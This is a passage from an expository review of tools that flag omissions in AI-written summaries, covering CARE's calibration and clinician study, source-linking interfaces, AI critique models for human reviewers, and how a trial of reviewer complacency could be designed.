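An AI model, GPT-5-mini, rates each source sentence as essential, relevant or not relevant, and as covered by the summary, partly covered or omitted. It gives each rating five times, and CARE converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages them. In the blood-pressure example, if the model rated the fainting as essential four times and relevant once, the fainting would score 0.9 for importance. If the model rated it as omitted all five times, it would score 1 for omission. The make of the monitor would also score 1 for omission, but 0 for importance. CARE flags a sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds.

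CARE flags nearly everything if its thresholds are too low and misses omissions if they are too high. Bedi and colleagues chose thresholds so that CARE would miss at most 15% of a document's omissions, on average across many documents. To measure this, they had a larger model, GPT-5, label the omissions, using a human-written summary of each document as a guide to what mattered.

They then tested 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from lowest to highest. To pass, a pair had to keep the unflagged share within 15% with 95% confidence. They stopped testing at the first failure. CARE uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. Without the fixed order and the stopping rule, the researchers could have tried hundreds of pairs and picked one that did well by luck.

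The method needs at least 19 labelled documents. If the true unflagged share were 15%, the chance of seeing no unflagged omissions in n documents would be at most 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 19. The two thresholds also have to be set together. When the team set the importance threshold first and then added a coverage threshold without testing the two together, the unflagged share rose to between 19% and 50%.

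| Documents | Average length in sentences | Source sentences flagged | Omissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Consultations | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72.2% | 92.1% |
| Discharge records with many notes | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% |

CARE met its target on all five kinds of document, but on the longer ones it flagged most of the text. In articles it flagged 72% of the sentences, so a reviewer might as well read the whole article.

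The thresholds are part of the reason. For consultations they were 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for being missing, so CARE could flag a sentence that the model rated essential once in five ratings and partly covered once in five. Another reason is that GPT-5 labelled 61% of the sentences in the discharge records as omissions, although the summaries were a tenth as long as the records and could not have held them all. Some of those sentences repeat one another, because doctors copy text from one note to the next.

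The 15% limit is an average, so individual results can be worse. In the long documents, CARE left at least one omission unflagged 56% to 94% of the time. The limit also depends on GPT-5's labels of what counts as an omission. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the consultations, the share of omissions left unflagged was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

Lin and colleagues take their salience scores from a smaller model trained on clinicians' summaries of past hospital stays, instead of asking a model what is important. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten top-ranked candidate omissions per summary from this system and from one in which an AI model judged importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 candidates from the first system and 3.3 from the second. A short ranked list is easier to use than flags on most of the record, but there is no limit on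 what it can leave out. The ranking would also copy clinicians' habits, so facts they routinely leave out would rank low. The clinicians judged the candidates but did not use them to correct a summary, so the test doesn't show whether the list would help a reviewer.

### What three clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues tested their flags in use. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of consultations or hospital stays, with the source alongside. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited it. Reviews were randomly assigned to show the flags (37) or not (38).

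| Average per review | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes spent | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The study's main result is the rise from 50.4% to 79.0% in omissions identified, but the 79.0% includes every omission CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3% that it had not flagged. Clinicians highlighted 60.3% in total, so they must have highlighted 38.0% that CARE had also flagged. That leaves 18.7%, about a third of the omissions CARE flagged, that clinicians did not highlight.

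They may have had good reason, because only 17.7% of the flags, or four or five of the 25 in a typical review, matched an omission on GPT-5's list. The clinicians' own highlights matched the list even less often (15.2%), which suggests that the clinicians and GPT-5 disagreed about what mattered.

The rise in the three clinicians' own detection of omissions, from 50.4% to 60.3%, could be due to chance (p = 0.08). All three improved, but they started from very different rates, highlighting 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions without flags.

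The flags did not clearly improve the edited summaries. GPT-5 checked 70 of them and found that editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. Clinicians did not score the final versions, so this is only an AI model's estimate, but it is the closest measure of what a later reader of the note would gain.

The figures for unsupported sentences allow a rare comparison between omissions and mistakes in the same reviews. Without flags, clinicians did no worse on omissions, highlighting 50.4% of them and removing or rewriting 47% of the unsupported sentences. However, they had instructions to look for missing content. They may also have rewritten some sentences without noticing that they were unsupported, and one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch. With flags, clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences, but they changed flagged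 ones no more often than unflagged ones (51% and 58%), so the flags probably do not explain the increase.

The three clinicians also co-authored the paper, and the flags came from an earlier version of the tool. Bedi and colleagues call the study preliminary.

### Links from a summary to its source

A more common aid is a link from each statement in a summary to the source passage it is based on. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested such links on medical notes. When a reader points at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lights up. Twenty people, most of them from a patient advisory council, answered questions about notes and their summaries, using the links half the time.

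When the summary contained a false statement, people answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. With links, they also took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. When experts had already corrected the summary, people answered correctly 90% of the time with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The false statements either contradicted the note or added something to it. None of the questions tested omissions, and links of this kind would do little to reveal them because every link starts from a phrase in the summary. In the wrong-number draft, pointing at "16 mmHg" would highlight "6 mmHg" in the report. In the no-fainting draft, every phrase links to a supporting passage, but none links to the passage about the fainting.

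Links can also run from the source to the summary. In *Traceable Text*, holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary reflects, so any unhighlighted text is missing from the summary. The designers hid this view by default to avoid distracting readers, and they did not test whether it helps people find omissions. In the blood-pressure report, both the fainting and the make of the monitor would be unhighlighted, so readers would still have to decide which omissions mattered. CARE's importance score is meant to make that decision for them.

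*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) applies a similar idea to collections of documents. It arranges the documents on a map by topic and shows which parts of the map a summary covers. In an example with 60 documents, a user can see that the summary omits a whole cluster, which would be hard to notice by checking the cited passages one by one.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a model that summarizes the records of patients with heart failure by answering a set of questions important to the disease. The model links each key detail to its source document. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often finished their chart reviews faster without becoming less accurate. An unanswered question would presumably leave a visible gap, as it did in the pharmacists' form, but the questions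 are the same for every patient with the disease, so they wouldn't cover a fact specific to one patient.

Easier checking can also make people more trusting. In *HoT* (2025), highlights that tied an answer to facts in the question cut checking time by nearly 25% but also made people more inclined to believe the answer was right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers against a document. Both saved time, but people given AI-written explanations relied on the answers more and were worse at spotting wrong ones than people given passages from the document. For complicated questions, the researchers suggest that people may judge answers more accurately if they are sent to the whole document.

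### Asking a model what is missing

The simplest completeness prompt asks the model that wrote a summary what it left out. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt the answer. The researchers had 13 models summarise texts at different lengths and tracked which information remained as the summaries got shorter. The models had consistent priorities, but asking the models did not reveal what those priorities were. The priorities also only weakly matched people's views of what mattered, so even an honest list of omissions might not include the ones a reader cared about.

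A more specific approach is to request questions that the shorter text no longer answers. *InfoLossQA* (2024) does this for simplified texts. For the no-fainting draft, a suitable question would be "Did anyone stop taking the drug?", with the answer taken from the original report. The reader gets the missing fact without having to search for it.

A second model can also write a critique for the reviewer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran an early test of this at OpenAI. Paid reviewers read summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and listed as many faults as they could. Some of them also saw eight critiques written by an AI model and could adopt any of them with a click. One critique was that a summary described a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it was in a video game.

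Reviewers with critiques listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. In summaries written to be misleading, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. The share of listed faults that were valid hardly changed (71% and 73%), so the reviewers had not simply accepted whatever the model suggested.

Complaints about coverage, meaning that the summary left something out, increased the most, while complaints about accuracy rose only modestly. This is encouraging for omissions, but most of the model's critiques concerned coverage, and most of the extra faults were minor. Complaints about coverage are also easy to produce, because a summary of a long passage always leaves something out. Saunders and colleagues counted the faults people listed but did not know how many omissions each summary contained, so they could not calculate a detection rate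 for omissions.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended this work to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, training a model called CriticGPT on programs in which people had planted faults. Reviewers who started from its critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than unaided reviewers, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Reviewers found a serious problem in 24% of these answers when they saw a critique, and in 6% when they did not.

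CriticGPT has to attach each comment to a quoted part of the answer. That works well for a wrong line, but a missing check has no line to quote, so the model has to quote a nearby one. McAleese and colleagues did not report results for omissions separately.

Newer AI critics still seem weak on omissions. When Litvak pooled the output of every AI system tested, the systems had caught 93 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all seven they missed were deletions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI comments on the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Missing content was the subject of 24.6% of people's comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments. These files have no source document to check against, which makes the task harder than reviewing a summary. For summaries, Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list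 the facts and check each one. A critique built that way might help reviewers more than the ones tested so far.

### Do people stop looking beyond the flags?

An aid that shows some omissions could lead reviewers to overlook the rest, as the medical students overlooked dangerous medicines that the alerts did not flag.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that this happens with AI reviews. In the study, 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted faults, either alone or starting from a review by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT reviews contained 42% of the faults on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone.

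If developers had searched as well as they did alone, and the faults they missed were unrelated to those ChatGPT missed, the two together would have found about 71% of the faults, since ChatGPT missed 58% and people missed half. People and ChatGPT probably found many of the same easy faults, so 71% is too high an expectation, but the lack of any gain suggests that people searched less. Across all the reviews, developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers working alone, and they saved no time.

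The other studies are harder to interpret. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who saw the model's critiques ended up with about 50% more critiques in total than unaided reviewers. They adopted about as many from the model as unaided reviewers wrote, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. They may have searched less, or the model's critiques may have already included the points they would have made.

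In the CARE study, flags did not seem to make clinicians less thorough. Clinicians with flags found about 51% of the omissions that CARE had not flagged (22.3 of 43.3 percentage points), while clinicians without flags found 50.4% of all omissions. The comparison is fair only if the unflagged omissions were as easy to notice as the others, which nobody knows. Three clinicians who helped to write the paper also had more reason than most to search carefully.

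The way an AI aid shows uncertainty may also affect how much people check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions in which one way of showing which relationships in an answer were uncertain led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They relied on the AI's own account of its uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere. Flags on missing facts could have the same effect, because they look like the result of a complete search.

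### Writing down expectations first

Reviewers might search more widely if they wrote down what the draft should contain before seeing the draft or any flags. Someone about to read a summary of a drug study could list the size of the effect, who took part and any side effects. If the summary left out side effects, that item would remain unticked. In the bicycle experiment, people who thought about their criteria before seeing a product relied less on its description.

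The nearest test with AI involved decisions, not drafts. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI system's findings at the start with radiologists who first recorded a provisional judgement. Those who judged first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Reviewers who write a list first might similarly dismiss a correct flag for something they had not thought of.

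Tufano and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which developers see the automated review only after submitting their own. This keeps their search independent, but a hurried developer may put little effort into the first review if an automated one will follow.

### What a trial would have to measure

To find out whether flags make reviewers less thorough, researchers would have to withhold some flags on purpose. They could plant several omissions in each draft, flag a random selection, and compare how often reviewers find the unflagged ones with how often unaided reviewers find the same omissions. This comparison was not possible in the CARE study because its tool determined which omissions went unflagged.

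The drafts should also contain mistakes, because flags on missing facts might draw reviewers' attention away from false statements. A trial that counted only omissions would miss this. Checking the corrected documents would show whether reviewers acted on the flags, and including some drafts with no omissions would show whether they added unnecessary material.

The unaided group needs as much time as the group that sees the flags. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the benefit of a second look for an effect of the flags. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of this kind, in which 50 students review scientific work. Each student submits a first review that they can't change, and then either sees AI feedback or continues alone for an equal period.

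Such a trial would have to be fairly large. By the formula used earlier for planted errors, it would need about 387 independent judgements in each group to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of unflagged omissions that reviewers find, and more if the same people make many of the judgements. It would also have to last long enough for reviewers to get used to the tool. The CARE clinicians had only two sessions each, which is too short to test this, because a doctor may stop reading the unflagged parts of the record after seeing hundreds of useful flags.
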